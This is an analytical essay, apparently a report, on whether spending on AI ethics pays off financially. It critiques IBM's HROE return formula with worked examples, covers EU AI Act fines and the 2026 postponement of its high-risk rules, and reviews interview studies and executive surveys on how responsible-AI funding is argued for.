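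The capability return comes from what the company learns or builds along the way. This part of the framework is based on an idea from finance. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A real option applies the same idea to a project. The company makes a small investment now so that it can make a larger one later if that proves worthwhile.

Suppose the bank pays $50,000 to build its bias test in a way that staff could later adapt for mortgages. Adapting it next year would cost $300,000. There is an even chance that the bank will start selling mortgages, in which case the adapted test will be worth $600,000. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. If the bank committed now to adapting the test, the expected benefit of $300,000 would equal the cost of the adaptation, and the bank would lose its initial $50,000. If it waits until it knows whether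 it will sell mortgages, it spends the $300,000 only when the test is worth $600,000. The expected gain is then half of $300,000, or $150,000. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, that gain is worth $135,000 today. Because the bank can choose not to adapt the test, it is $85,000 better off after subtracting the initial $50,000.

The full formula is:

HROE = (sum over all years of d × (F + R + C) − (I + K)) ÷ (I + K)

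F, R and C are the financial, reputational and capability returns in a given year, and d is the value today of a dollar received in that year. I is the original investment and K is the extra money spent on options. If there are several options, the company divides K among them, and C is their total return. Without R, C and K, this is the ordinary ROI formula with the benefits discounted to today's money.

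### How the example gets from 440% to 385%

Bevilacqua and colleagues illustrate the formula with a company with $100 million in revenue considering a $1 million platform to manage the risks of its AI systems. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act included fines of up to 6% of revenue, which would be $6 million for this company. In the example, enforcement begins in year two, when a dollar is worth 90 cents in today's money. Avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million, so after paying for the platform the company gains $4.4 million, an ROI of 440%.

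They then add good press coverage in year two, which the company values at $500,000. Finally, the managers realise that the platform could also save $500,000 in software testing in year two, if they spend another $300,000 on it now. In millions of dollars, the three steps look like this:

| | Fine only | Plus press coverage | Plus software testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
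| Returns in today's money | 5.40 | 5.85 | 6.30 |
| Net present value | 4.40 | 4.85 | 5.00 |
| ROI | 440% | 485% | 385% |

In the last step, adding the testing feature lowers the ROI by 100 percentage points even though the feature makes money. The feature costs $300,000 and returns $450,000 in today's money, so its own ROI is 50%, far below the 485% ROI without it, and this lowers the average. The net present value still rises by $150,000, from $4.85 million to $5 million. A manager who chose by ROI alone would reject the feature and leave the company poorer. Even if cash is short, the right comparison is between the feature's 50% and whatever else the $300,000 could earn.

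The testing feature is also a poor example of a real option, because the managers know its cost and savings from the start and decide immediately. The mortgage test was valuable because the bank could wait for information. HROE users must calculate the value of being able to wait before they can enter it.

The paper's discounting is also slightly unusual. It subtracts the company's 10% cost of capital from one dollar, so a dollar received in a year is worth 90 cents. The standard method divides the dollar by 1.1, which gives about 91 cents and an ROI of 445%. A dollar received in ten years is worth 35 cents by the paper's method and 39 cents by the standard one. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of the example's main assumption.

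### A fine that is certain without the platform

The example assumes that a regulator will definitely fine the company the full $6 million if the company does not buy the platform, and definitely won't if it does. But a company without the platform might follow the law anyway, or break it without the regulator noticing, and a company with the platform might still break the law.

Let p be the amount by which the platform lowers the probability of the fine. The expected benefit in today's money is then $5.4 million × p, and the ROI on the $1 million platform is:

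ROI = 5.4p − 1

The company breaks even when 5.4p equals 1, so the platform has to lower the probability of the fine by about 18.5 percentage points, for example from 25% to 6.5%. If the platform lowers it by only 2 points, say from 3% to 1%, it removes two-thirds of the risk, but the expected benefit is $108,000. The company then has an expected loss of $892,000, an ROI of −89%.

Adding the other two returns at their original values improves the result to −22%, but the figure now depends heavily on the value of the press coverage, which the company guessed. That value is more than four times that of the reduced risk of a fine.

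Other simplifications in the example make the platform look less worthwhile. The example includes only one year of avoided fines, although the platform might work for years. If the platform lowered the risk of a $6 million fine in each of five years, it would break even with a reduction of 4.5 percentage points a year. Running costs of $200,000 a year would raise that to 7.9 points. So the platform could be a sensible purchase, but a company can't know without an estimate of p.

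A company may also be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) offers a way to include this in the value of an AI investment:

Risk-adjusted value = expected value − λ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible results are spread, and λ is how much the company dislikes that spread. If the platform removes a 10% chance of the fine altogether, the expected saving is $540,000, which doesn't cover the $1 million cost. But removing the fine's standard deviation of $1.62 million is worth another $810,000 when λ is 0.5, and the total of $1.35 million justifies the purchase. If the platform only cuts the chance from 10% to 8%, the total is about $186,000, because most of the uncertainty remains. *AI Governance through Markets* argues that λ is low when investors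 are excited about AI, which makes protection harder to sell.

### The fines in the AI Act as adopted

The final AI Act dropped the 6% figure. Its text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue for banned uses of AI, and at €15 million or 3% for breaking most other rules. The limit for most companies is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies get the lower of the two. An amendment adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size, except for banned uses.

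The results below repeat the example with these maximum fines, treating a euro as equal to a dollar:

| Maximum fine | ROI if the platform certainly prevents it | Fall in probability needed to break even | ROI if the probability falls by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million (original example) | 440% | 18.5 points | −89% |
| 35 million (banned use) | 3,050% | 3.2 points | −37% |
| 15 million (most other rules) | 1,250% | 7.4 points | −73% |
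| 3 million (most other rules, lower limit) | 170% | 37 points | −95% |

The platform is meant for managing risk, so the two bottom rows fit it best. The fine the company could avoid is half as large as in the original example if the company counts as a small mid-cap, and two and a half times as large if it does not. Even the €35 million fine would not justify the platform if the platform lowered the probability of the fine by only 2 points.

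These are maximum fines, and regulators can impose smaller ones or give a warning. If the typical fine for breaking most other rules were a tenth of the €15 million maximum, the platform would have to lower the probability of such a fine by 74 percentage points.

The example's timing was also optimistic. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the high-risk rules were delayed to December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing. A company that bought the platform when HROE appeared could not have broken those rules for more than four years. With a four-year wait, the break-even point for the €15 million fine rises from 7.4 to 10.2 points. The duties also generally won't apply to a private company's system that is already on the market by that date, unless its design later changes significantly. For a lender with an old model it doesn't plan to redesign, p could be close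 to zero.

Data protection fines give some idea of how large fines can get. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts total fines under the GDPR at more than €7 billion since 2018, including €1.2 billion against Meta. To estimate its own probability of being fined, a company would also need to know how many similar companies broke the rules, how many of those were fined, and ideally whether the ones with risk-management platforms did better.

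### Counting the same benefit twice

The framework's lists of financial and reputational returns overlap. For example, the financial list includes the cost of recruiting and keeping staff, and the reputational list also includes recruitment and retention. Suppose the bank's good name persuades four employees to stay, and replacing each would have cost $50,000. The bank has saved $200,000, but a team that worked through the lists separately could count the saving twice and report $400,000.

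Bevilacqua and colleagues describe reputation as a path that eventually leads to financial returns, which implies that the same money should be counted only once. But their formula adds the reputational and financial terms, and the paper gives no rule for separating them. A team could avoid double counting by entering a reputational gain only if it can name the revenue or saving the gain will produce and confirm that the financial list doesn't already include it.

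Using a fall in share price to value a company's reputation can also lead to double counting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Facebook lost roughly $100 billion in market value in the two weeks after the Cambridge Analytica revelations of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users. Besides damage to Facebook's reputation, the fall probably reflected investors' expectations of fines, lawsuits and stricter privacy laws. A company that used the whole fall to value its reputation and then added the fines it hoped to avoid would be counting the fines twice.

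The evidence for reputational returns often comes from what people say they would do. Bevilacqua and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which nearly 70% of employees said they were more likely to accept a job offer from an organisation they considered environmentally and socially responsible. The question was about a company's overall conduct, and, as in Morley's survey, respondents did not have to act on their answers. Bevilacqua and colleagues distinguish such stated preferences from measures of actual behaviour. The bank could measure behaviour by checking whether more candidates accept its job offers after it announces its bias testing, though it would also have to allow for changes in pay and the job market.

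This weakness matters a great deal for fairness work, because Bevilacqua and colleagues expect investments in reducing bias to bring mostly reputational returns, whereas they expect privacy work to bring in revenue. If they are right, the bank's case for its bias test depends mainly on the least reliable part of the formula.

### Harm to people outside the company

The paper sorts returns by who provides them: shareholders, governments, employees or customers. A loan applicant the bank wrongly refuses does not clearly fit any of these groups, so her loss is an externality that the formula usually leaves out.

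Suppose the $1 million platform saves applicants $2 million in today's money and lowers the probability of the fine by 2 percentage points. The company would still calculate a loss of $892,000 and reject the purchase, because it counts only the effect on the fine. The fine barely matters to society, because the public budget receives what the company pays. Society would gain $1 million from the purchase, since it prevents $2 million of harm and costs $1 million.

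Bevilacqua and colleagues recognise that organisations may need to consider a wider set of people. IBM also tells users of its *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator v0.8.5*, an online version of the formula, last updated in August 2024, to consider "the impact on society at large". But they have to do so separately, because the calculator's only inputs are the company's returns, its costs and a discount factor. There is no input for probabilities. A user could multiply a fine by its probability before entering it, but the first of the calculator's ten built-in examples is the paper's own, in which the platform is certain to prevent the fine.

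### From avoiding losses to creating value

Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is "not backed by data" and say they hope to collect some. Yet in the same discussion they write that organisations can now identify the "true total return" on AI ethics. That claim overstates what the framework does, because a formula only specifies which numbers a company needs, and the company still has to find them. In their January 2024 summary, they more modestly call the work a first step towards methods of measurement.

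The group wrote its next publications for managers. In July 2024 it published an article in *California Management Review* that divided the reasons for ethics spending into "loss aversion" and "value generation". "Loss aversion" here means avoiding losses, not the psychological tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *Why invest in AI ethics and governance?*, a report from the IBM Institute for Business Value also from 2024, presents these two categories to executives. The loss-aversion reasons include avoiding fines and legal costs, protecting the brand and keeping up with competitors. The value-generation reasons include more productive employees, new market opportunities and technology that the company can reuse.

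The report advises companies to use both but to move beyond the first, which it describes as reactive. An avoided loss of $1 million is worth as much to a company as an extra profit of $1 million, so changing the emphasis doesn't raise the return by itself, but some of the gains are easier to measure. A senior vice president at Fidelity Investments, an American financial firm, says in the report that companies spend far more when each project builds its own safeguards that nobody else can reuse. The executive gives no figures, but the claim is easy to check. If five of the bank's teams would each pay $60,000 for their own documentation system, and one shared system costs $200,000, the bank saves $100,000 by sharing. This saving appears in its invoices and doesn't depend on what a regulator does.

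However, the bank would save the same $100,000 even if the shared system did nothing for fairness. A team that has to prove its value in this way may prefer software that saves money over a bias fix that helps applicants. The report also lists protecting vulnerable people as a way to generate value, but most of that value goes to the people protected, and the report does not explain how it would become income. Reggie Townsend, who leads the data ethics practice at the software company SAS, told IBM that work that adds nothing to profit looks like charity, and "charity doesn't get funded for very long".

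According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, the group validated the framework through conversations with more than 30 organisations. Such conversations can show whether managers recognise the three kinds of return and find them useful, but not that a platform will bring in $5.4 million. Oxford Economics' *Why invest in AI ethics and governance?* (2025) adds that the consultancy interviewed executives and AI experts 15 times for the project, and that IBM's report published the takeaways from four interviews. Four success stories can illustrate a method, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds.

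IBM also benefits commercially if customers believe that ethics spending is profitable. Three of HROE's five authors worked there, and the laboratory that first released the paper is a joint venture of IBM and Notre Dame. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the wider three-year project, according to *The AI ethics trust engine*, a 2025 survey report from the IBM Institute for Business Value that claims to validate the holistic approach. Both of the institute's reports open with advertisements for IBM's consulting and AI software, and the framework's worked example is a company deciding whether to buy an AI risk platform. IBM's interest doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can redo it, but the estimates need support from researchers who have no commercial interest in the result.

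### What 34 managers said about their reasons

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues interviewed 34 managers from various sectors about how they explain spending on AI ethics. The study drew on Karl Weick's theory of "sense-making", which concerns the stories people use to understand decisions, and found two main stories. The instrumental story was that the spending made or saved money, and the values-based story was that it was right or fitted what the company stood for.

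People saw instrumental reasoning as effective because it focuses on quick, measurable results. But it can lead managers to neglect slower benefits, and staff or customers may conclude that the company is insincere. Value-based reasoning encouraged accountability and got executives involved, but it often failed to produce clear actions. A manager who says the bank should treat people fairly still has to decide which test to run and who will pay for it.

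The risk of seeming insincere is a problem for HROE because it makes the reputational return depend partly on the company's motives. Suppose the bank expects $450,000 from improved trust, and a newspaper then publishes the spreadsheet behind that figure. Some customers may decide that the bank cares about fairness only when it is profitable, which would reduce the return even though the bias test works as well as before.

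Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues recommend a "holistic" approach that combines values-based and financial reasoning. This is plausible, since values can set the aim and financial reasoning can help choose how to reach it. But the interviews could not test whether companies that combine them earn more. The claim that perceived insincerity lowers ROI relies on earlier research into how employees respond to corporate social responsibility, not on financial data from the 34 managers' companies. The reason a manager gives in an interview may also differ from the one that persuaded the finance department.

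### A test in Bangladesh

Researchers outside the IBM and Notre Dame group have also examined HROE. In their master's thesis at Lund University in Sweden, *Implementing AI Ethics in Bangladesh's Emerging IT Sector*, Elahi and Srinivasa (2024) suggested testing the framework in Bangladeshi companies. For *Ethical AI in Unregulated Environments*, a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems, Elahi, Srinivasa and Emruli (2025) interviewed AI professionals in Bangladesh and reported on some of HROE's claims. The law there puts little pressure on companies to work ethically. Because a company faces few local fines, it can't rely on avoiding them, which is the main benefit in HROE's own example.

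The main pressure came from international clients, who required ethical measures. Practitioners said that meeting these requirements had brought their companies both income and a better reputation. Elahi and colleagues conclude that their research "empirically validates aspects" of HROE. The interviews do support the idea that companies can receive both kinds of return, but "validates" is a strong word because the interviews don't measure the size of the returns or compare them with the cost.

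HROE's assumption of certainty is nevertheless fairly reasonable when a client requires the work. Suppose a foreign client tells a software company in Dhaka that it will sign a contract only if the company first does $20,000 of privacy work. The contract would bring in $60,000 of profit before that expense. The company knows that it will lose the contract if it refuses and will probably win it if it agrees, so p is close to 1 and the ROI is close to 200%. The manager doesn't have to estimate the chance of a scandal or the monetary value of trust.

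Projects without such a client had less protection. Tight deadlines, pressure for quick returns and weak local oversight held back ethical work, and insecure methods could become entrenched. Elahi and colleagues found that in these projects, personal moral duty and managers' attitudes significantly affected what companies did. The same Dhaka company might therefore protect the data of its foreign client's users carefully, while protection for users of its local products depends on who manages the project.

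## Arguments that won funding, 2023 to 2026

A foreign client who makes privacy work a condition of a contract settles who pays for it, but most people who want money for responsible-AI work have to persuade their own managers. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, interviewed 14 people with responsible-AI jobs in industry between June 2021 and February 2022. Some recalled often having to answer questions such as "why do we need to pay for ethics assessments?" and "why should we put in the time?" Others had to explain what AI ethics was worth to a start-up.

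Many of the interviewees had created their own jobs or were the first to hold them, so they had no predecessor's successes to point to. Rismani and Moon also analysed 79 job advertisements. Employers advertising for managers asked for strong business acumen, which suggests that they expected them to make a business case.

### Sixteen practitioners on what had worked

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had persuaded companies to do more responsible AI work, whereas earlier interview studies had mostly asked about obstacles. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. All had seen or controlled how a company set its priorities for this work. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. Half worked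 for companies with more than 50,000 employees.

The researchers sorted the answers into six groups of motives: outside pressure from the press and customers, regulation, the company's finances and legal form, fit with its commercial goals, its culture and the individuals in it, and how easy the work was. Almost every motive could also backfire.

Because the interviews concentrated on successes, they show that an argument worked somewhere but not how often it failed elsewhere. The paper also reports what made the work a higher priority at a company, but not how much money followed. Two of the three authors worked for Arthur, a responsible-AI company, so they had some interest in finding that companies can be persuaded.

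### Bad press and paying customers

All 16 participants said that fear of bad publicity motivated their companies. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready, and a few used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures. A bank that has never had a scandal can use another bank's to make a plausible estimate of the cost, and the example makes the risk feel real. But the list leaves out banks that skipped bias tests and had no trouble, so it can't be used to work out how likely a scandal is, and a manager who relies on it will probably overestimate the likelihood.

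Press coverage also makes lawsuits more likely. A participant from the entertainment industry pointed out that even a weak case can reach discovery, when a company has to hand over internal documents that may be embarrassing.

Fear of bad press can also lead companies to hide their responsible AI work. A participant at a social media company said the company was working on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about it or do anything visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Good press did little to offset this fear. The only notable example was a public ethics award, which one organisation then felt it had to live up to.

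The arrival of generative AI made more people aware of possible harms, but often made companies even keener to release products. One participant said responsible AI had become more prominent but still lost ground because the business side gained more momentum.

Thirteen participants mentioned customers. One who worked at a bank said that people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. Another, at a small company in the hiring business, said the company would make no profit unless underserved communities and small firms trusted it. A third asked why a company would leave "customers on the table" through unfair practices. This third argument fits the loan model well, because the bank loses business whenever the model rejects someone who would have repaid. The bank could measure the loss by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects and seeing how many repay.

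The customer argument fails when the person harmed isn't the one paying. An employer buys screening software, for example, but the job applicant suffers from its mistakes. The argument also fails when customers can't tell whether a company is treating them fairly. One participant said that many fairness issues were too technical to help explain this to consumers.

### Good years and bad years

Some organisations have more freedom to spend on ethics because of how they raise money. Two participants found non-profits more receptive, and one worked for a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes benefiting the public. Two had paid for projects with outside grants, which allowed them to study fairness for longer. A start-up that was not raising money could also worry less about what investors expected.

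Wang and colleagues also concluded that ethics work often grows and shrinks with the economy. Five participants said they had more resources when the market was good, which let them "focus on impact rather than revenue", as one put it. Three described hiring freezes and heavier workloads in the recent downturn, which made it easy for ethics work to be neglected.

A company can produce this pattern without deciding that ethics matters less. Suppose the bank has $1 million for ten projects that cost $100,000 each, and ranks them by expected return. The bias test, with an estimated ROI of 20%, ranks last. If a recession leads the bank to cut the budget by 10%, it drops the test and still funds the other nine projects in full. The test's expected benefit may be the same as before, because a recession doesn't reduce a model's bias.

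Wang and colleagues suggest that venture capitalists could smooth out these swings by supporting the work in lean years, though their own money would probably be short then. The finding itself comes from a handful of people describing one downturn, and the economy doesn't explain every cut, since Meta split up its second team while its revenue was growing strongly.

### Selling ethics as something the company already wants

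The closure of ethics teams at large technology companies helped some advocates elsewhere. Seven participants said that news of other companies mistreating or closing such teams gave their own employers a reason to stand out by doing the opposite. One of them, at an electronics company, added that it was easier to compete with better-funded rivals on responsibility than on generative AI.

But a company can claim to be more responsible without spending much. A participant said that because nobody agrees on what is enough, "you don't have to do much to try to demonstrate" responsibility. If customers can't tell a company that tests thoroughly for bias from one that only publishes a web page about responsibility, the company gets a better return on its money from the web page.

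Others argued that the work would save money in the long term by avoiding "ethical debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that engineers have to fix later. Some borrowed the company's own language. If the chief executive had written to staff about rigour and quality, they presented a bias test as an example of both. Even so, ten participants said that responsible AI came second to a useful product and financial success. Some had found that a number and a user's story worked best together, but seven wanted better ways to produce the number.

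Adopting another team's goals can change the purpose of the ethics work. One participant told colleagues who wanted as much data as possible that a more transparent system would make people talk more, which would produce more data. That may have won support for transparency, but anyone worried about privacy might reasonably want the company to collect less.

A single executive could sometimes decide whether the work was funded. One chief executive came back inspired from FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and others worried about their personal reputations. Executives could also resist because they didn't want to set a precedent they would be held to later, or because an earlier effort hadn't proved worthwhile. Nine participants mentioned people who did the work because they were good people or thought it was right, and one said that appealing to colleagues'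 morals often worked. One risk was that an enthusiastic volunteer might measure fairness by a definition the company had already rejected.

Finally, companies were more likely to accept work that was easy. One participant at a healthcare start-up made a change while the company was moving to new hardware anyway. A participant in finance said a team already paid to clean up data could also check the data for fairness. Another participant offered teams less compliance paperwork if they could show they were dealing with ethical concerns.

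The timing of reviews was harder to get right. Teams resent a review when they think a product is finished, but the finance participant said that about 80% of the models at that company never got past the experimental stage. If a review cost $5,000 and the company launched 20 of every 100 models it started, reviewing all 100 at the start would cost $500,000, or $25,000 per launched model. Reviewing only the 20 just before launch would cost $100,000, but any serious fix would then delay a launch.

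One compromise was the "time-box", in which a team agreed to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks to work on the problem. The participant who used it found it helpful because teams knew when the delay would end. However, the team only had to show that it had made an effort, which doesn't help users if the problem remains. A participant who accepted such compromises said that ethics staff tried to be a steering wheel and not a gate, and admitted that they would never achieve anything radical.

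### What advocates say in the meeting

*RAI Advocacy* (2025) looked more closely at how people make these arguments. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates of responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company, which also employed two of the researchers. Only eight had the work in their official job descriptions. Six volunteered for formal tasks such as training colleagues, and the other eight raised concerns as they came up.

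The researchers identified 14 strategies for handling five common difficulties, from colleagues who had never heard of responsible AI to teams that didn't know how to fix a problem. Several strategies resembled those in Wang's interviews, such as citing embarrassing failures or showing that a safer product would attract users, while others concerned the format of the request.

One advocate presented executives with a table of about 50 rows that rated the company's progress as "crawl", "walk" or "run". Every row was red and said "crawl". When the executives asked for "walk", the advocate told them how many people it would take and how long. This approach largely avoids the ROI problem, though it works only if the red rows embarrass the executives. Once they have accepted the goal, they need to know only the staff and time required, which are much easier to estimate than the financial return.

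Internal policies helped in a similar way. Where a review committee could stop a launch, advocates didn't have to argue that the product should meet the committee's minimum standard. Many still avoided citing the rules directly when they could persuade a team another way.

Some advocates found it best not to mention responsible AI. They talked instead about good design, or asked a team to imagine what might go wrong in a year's time. One pointed out to colleagues that their decision to keep AI away from confidential emails already counted as protecting privacy. These tactics can get the work done, but they hide its cost, as volunteering does, and the ethics team gets no credit for the benefit.

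Arguing in business terms didn't always work. One advocate, who had grown up in East Africa, based a presentation for an executive on what customers wanted. The executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist and kept returning to that. Another advocate's manager wanted research proposals on inclusion or sustainability to include a metric, such as how much carbon the research would remove. The advocate called this "an impossible ask".

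Making the case also takes unpaid time and energy. Advocates described leaders repeatedly refusing their plans and requests for resources. One eventually concentrated on colleagues who already cared, because working with the others was too draining. That is sensible for a tired volunteer, but it leaves the least careful teams without the advocate's help.

Duran and colleagues relied on advocates' self-reports and did not test which strategies worked. A large company could test them fairly simply by randomly assigning similar product teams to hear the case for the same bias test in terms of law, customers or fairness, and then counting how many teams in each group paid for it.

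### Does a law keep the money coming?

Law is the strongest of these arguments, because a manager who refuses to fund legally required work has to justify the refusal. Nearly all of Wang's participants mentioned compliance. One finance company followed stricter standards than the law required in case the rules tightened, and a participant at another company hoped that voluntary action would persuade regulators not to impose harsher rules. But another participant in finance saw a reason to do only the minimum, since a future law might conflict with whatever the company had built.

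Regulation sometimes blocked the work. Limits on collecting sensitive data can stop a company from checking whether its model treats groups differently, and one participant got round this by recording pronouns instead of gender. The EU has loosened its rules on using such data. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends that permission to organisations that use such systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

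The GDPR is the longest test of whether a legal duty protects a budget. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, a survey by an association of privacy professionals, the median privacy budget was $375,000 for the third year in a row. At 3% annual inflation, a budget that stays flat for two years loses almost 6% of its purchasing power. However, 22% of respondents were changing their approach to compliance because regulators had acted against someone else.

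More recent figures look worse. ISACA, another professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide for its *State of Privacy 2026*. The median privacy team had five people, compared with eight a year earlier, and 43% of respondents considered their privacy budget underfunded. Different people may have answered each year, so the same teams did not necessarily shrink, and the 43% may partly reflect that staff in most departments would like more money. Neither association compared companies covered by the GDPR with similar ones that were not. Still, the figures give little reason to think that a legal duty to protect data guarantees steady funding, and the law lets companies decide how many people to assign to the work.

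The AI Act seemed likely to make spending on AI ethics easier to justify, as the GDPR had done for privacy. IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), produced with the governance company Credo AI, named new laws and standards among the reasons organisations were prioritising AI governance. According to Treasury & Risk (2025), 77% of participants in an IAPP survey said their organisation was working on AI governance, but 49% said people there did not understand their obligations, which makes it hard to ask for money to meet them.

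The EU then postponed the duty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) began the process of amending the Act on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for standalone systems, including those used in credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

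The official explanation was that standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that without technical standards, companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

The amendment left other duties in place and added a new ban. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that, from August 2026, companies still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. The amendment also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Advocates working on image generators therefore gained a legal argument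 in the same year that colleagues working on loan models had one postponed.

### What a 16-month delay does to a business case

Suppose the bank must pay $100,000 for a bias test to comply with the high-risk rules. If it can wait 16 months and earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the test costs about $88,000 in today's terms. If the managers also see a one-in-four chance that lawmakers will drop the requirement before then, the expected cost falls to about $66,000, so the bank expects to save about $34,000 by waiting.

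This is the real-option reasoning from the HROE framework, but here it favours delay, because the company may never have to pay. The more often lawmakers change a deadline, the stronger the case for waiting. A rival bank that prepared on time for August 2026 has already spent the full $100,000, and its finance chief may be slower to approve the next spending request justified by a future law.

The calculation leaves out the people the model wrongly refuses during those 16 months. It also assumes that the test will cost the same in 2027, when many companies may want auditors at once. If the price rose by half, the expected cost of waiting would be about $99,100 and the saving would almost disappear.

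In the United States, President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, but it imposed few direct duties on a company such as the bank. For most advocates, its revocation weakened the argument that stricter federal rules were coming. Duran and colleagues conducted their interviews while American policy still favoured responsible AI, and warned that advocacy might differ in companies eager to follow the political mood.

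No survey yet seems to have compared the same companies' responsible-AI budgets before and after these changes. The nearest evidence is a survey of perceived risks in IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), in which nearly 600 specialists in fields such as privacy and AI governance each chose three risks from a list of 22. A political focus on "deprioritizing governance" ranked among the top ten. The specialists may be right to worry, but they could have given the same answer even if their budgets had grown.

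A convincing study would follow companies from before November 2025, when the Commission proposed the amendment, because managers may have started to wait then. It would also need a comparison group of companies whose deadlines did not move. Otherwise, a weaker economy could explain a fall in spending, or the spread of AI could explain a rise.

### The dispute over arguing from profit

Profit may look like the most dependable reason for a company to act, since laws can be late and sympathetic executives can leave. In *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise*, Xie, Eslami and Zimmerman urge researchers to replace "ethics vs. business" with "ethics and business". They argue that researchers often propose designs that companies have no financial reason to adopt, so the research helps nobody. Their main example is the dark pattern, a design that manipulates people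 into spending more time or money. Dark patterns are still common after years of criticism from researchers.

Xie and colleagues propose ideation, which means producing several designs before choosing one. They offer no data on how often this succeeds, but if each idea had a 10% chance of earning as much as the original while doing less harm, a team with ten independent ideas would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. The best argument for ideation is that it can help users now, without waiting for a new law or for managers to care less about money. Xie and colleagues also want conferences to reward research that companies could use, and they say that other responsible-AI research should continue.

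Looking for a less harmful design that earns as much is least likely to succeed when the harm itself produces the income. If a subscription service makes $1 million a year from people who can't find the cancel button, every design with a visible button will lose much of that income. Any one design then has almost no chance of earning as much as the original, and trying ten hardly improves the odds.

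Critics of profit-based arguments object mainly that a company that funds ethics work for profit won't fund the parts that lose money. Suppose a bank's lending model wrongly refuses 1,000 good applicants a year. Better data would correct 600 of those refusals at a cost of $60,000, and the added customers would bring in $120,000 of profit. Correcting the other 400 would take a $200,000 redesign and bring in $80,000, so the bank pays for the data and rejects the redesign. If each refusal costs an applicant $1,000 in more expensive credit, the redesign would have saved those 400 people $400,000, twice its cost.

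The bank can then advertise a fairer model. The second objection is that a company that spends on ethics for its reputation has a reason to spend as little as it can to get that reputation. Wang and colleagues, who themselves offer many profit-based strategies, concede that companies often have more incentive for ethics washing than for substantive work. They also accept that their suggestions may be "more of a patch than a treatment", and that critics could see them as legitimising the system that causes the problem.

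Supporters can reply that 600 people got loans, but the project's effect on the other 400 is harder to judge. The first project might help them, because the bank now has better data, experienced staff and a measurement of the remaining gap. Two of Wang's participants thought that even performative commitments could lead to real action. But the project might also hurt them if the bank tells regulators that it has dealt with the problem, or if its staff learn to propose only profitable fixes. Neither side has evidence on which outcome is more common.

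Advocates can use different arguments for different applicants. The profit argument is honest and probably effective for the first 600. For the other 400, it would require inflated figures, and a finance chief who noticed might doubt the next request too. Those 400 need a law, a grant or a manager willing to accept a loss on their behalf.

A government could also change what is profitable. Wang and colleagues suggest tax incentives for public benefit corporations, with requirements strict enough to keep out companies that only want the label. The redesign loses the bank $120,000, so a slightly larger tax credit would make it profitable. Taxpayers would pay about $120,000 and the applicants would gain $400,000, provided someone checked that the redesigned model recognised them.

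## Whether ethics spending pays: surveys and outcome studies, 2022 to 2026

Advocates who argue that ethics spending is profitable need figures to support the claim, and several large firms now publish them. In these firms' surveys, most executives say responsible AI pays. The firms also sell consulting, software or audits for AI. Academic researchers have looked for a financial effect mainly in share prices and in what customers say they would pay.

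### What executives told EY, PwC and IBM

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, has focused on the consequences of neglecting governance. In September 2026, EY (2026) reported that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of autonomous AI. The survey covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Nearly all the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline, and 36% had had an AI incident with material negative effects.

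Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems. EY sells similar help, which its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises as evidence, controls and human oversight. The return on a review also depends on how much the problems it finds would have cost. For example, a company that spends $50,000 on a review and avoids a $30,000 loss is $20,000 worse off.

A year earlier, EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives with some responsibility for AI, at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue across 21 countries. Ninety-nine per cent reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. That is less than 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the sample. The estimate also depends on what executives counted as a loss. The second most common problem, after breaking AI regulations, was a setback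 to sustainability goals, whose cost is hard to estimate.

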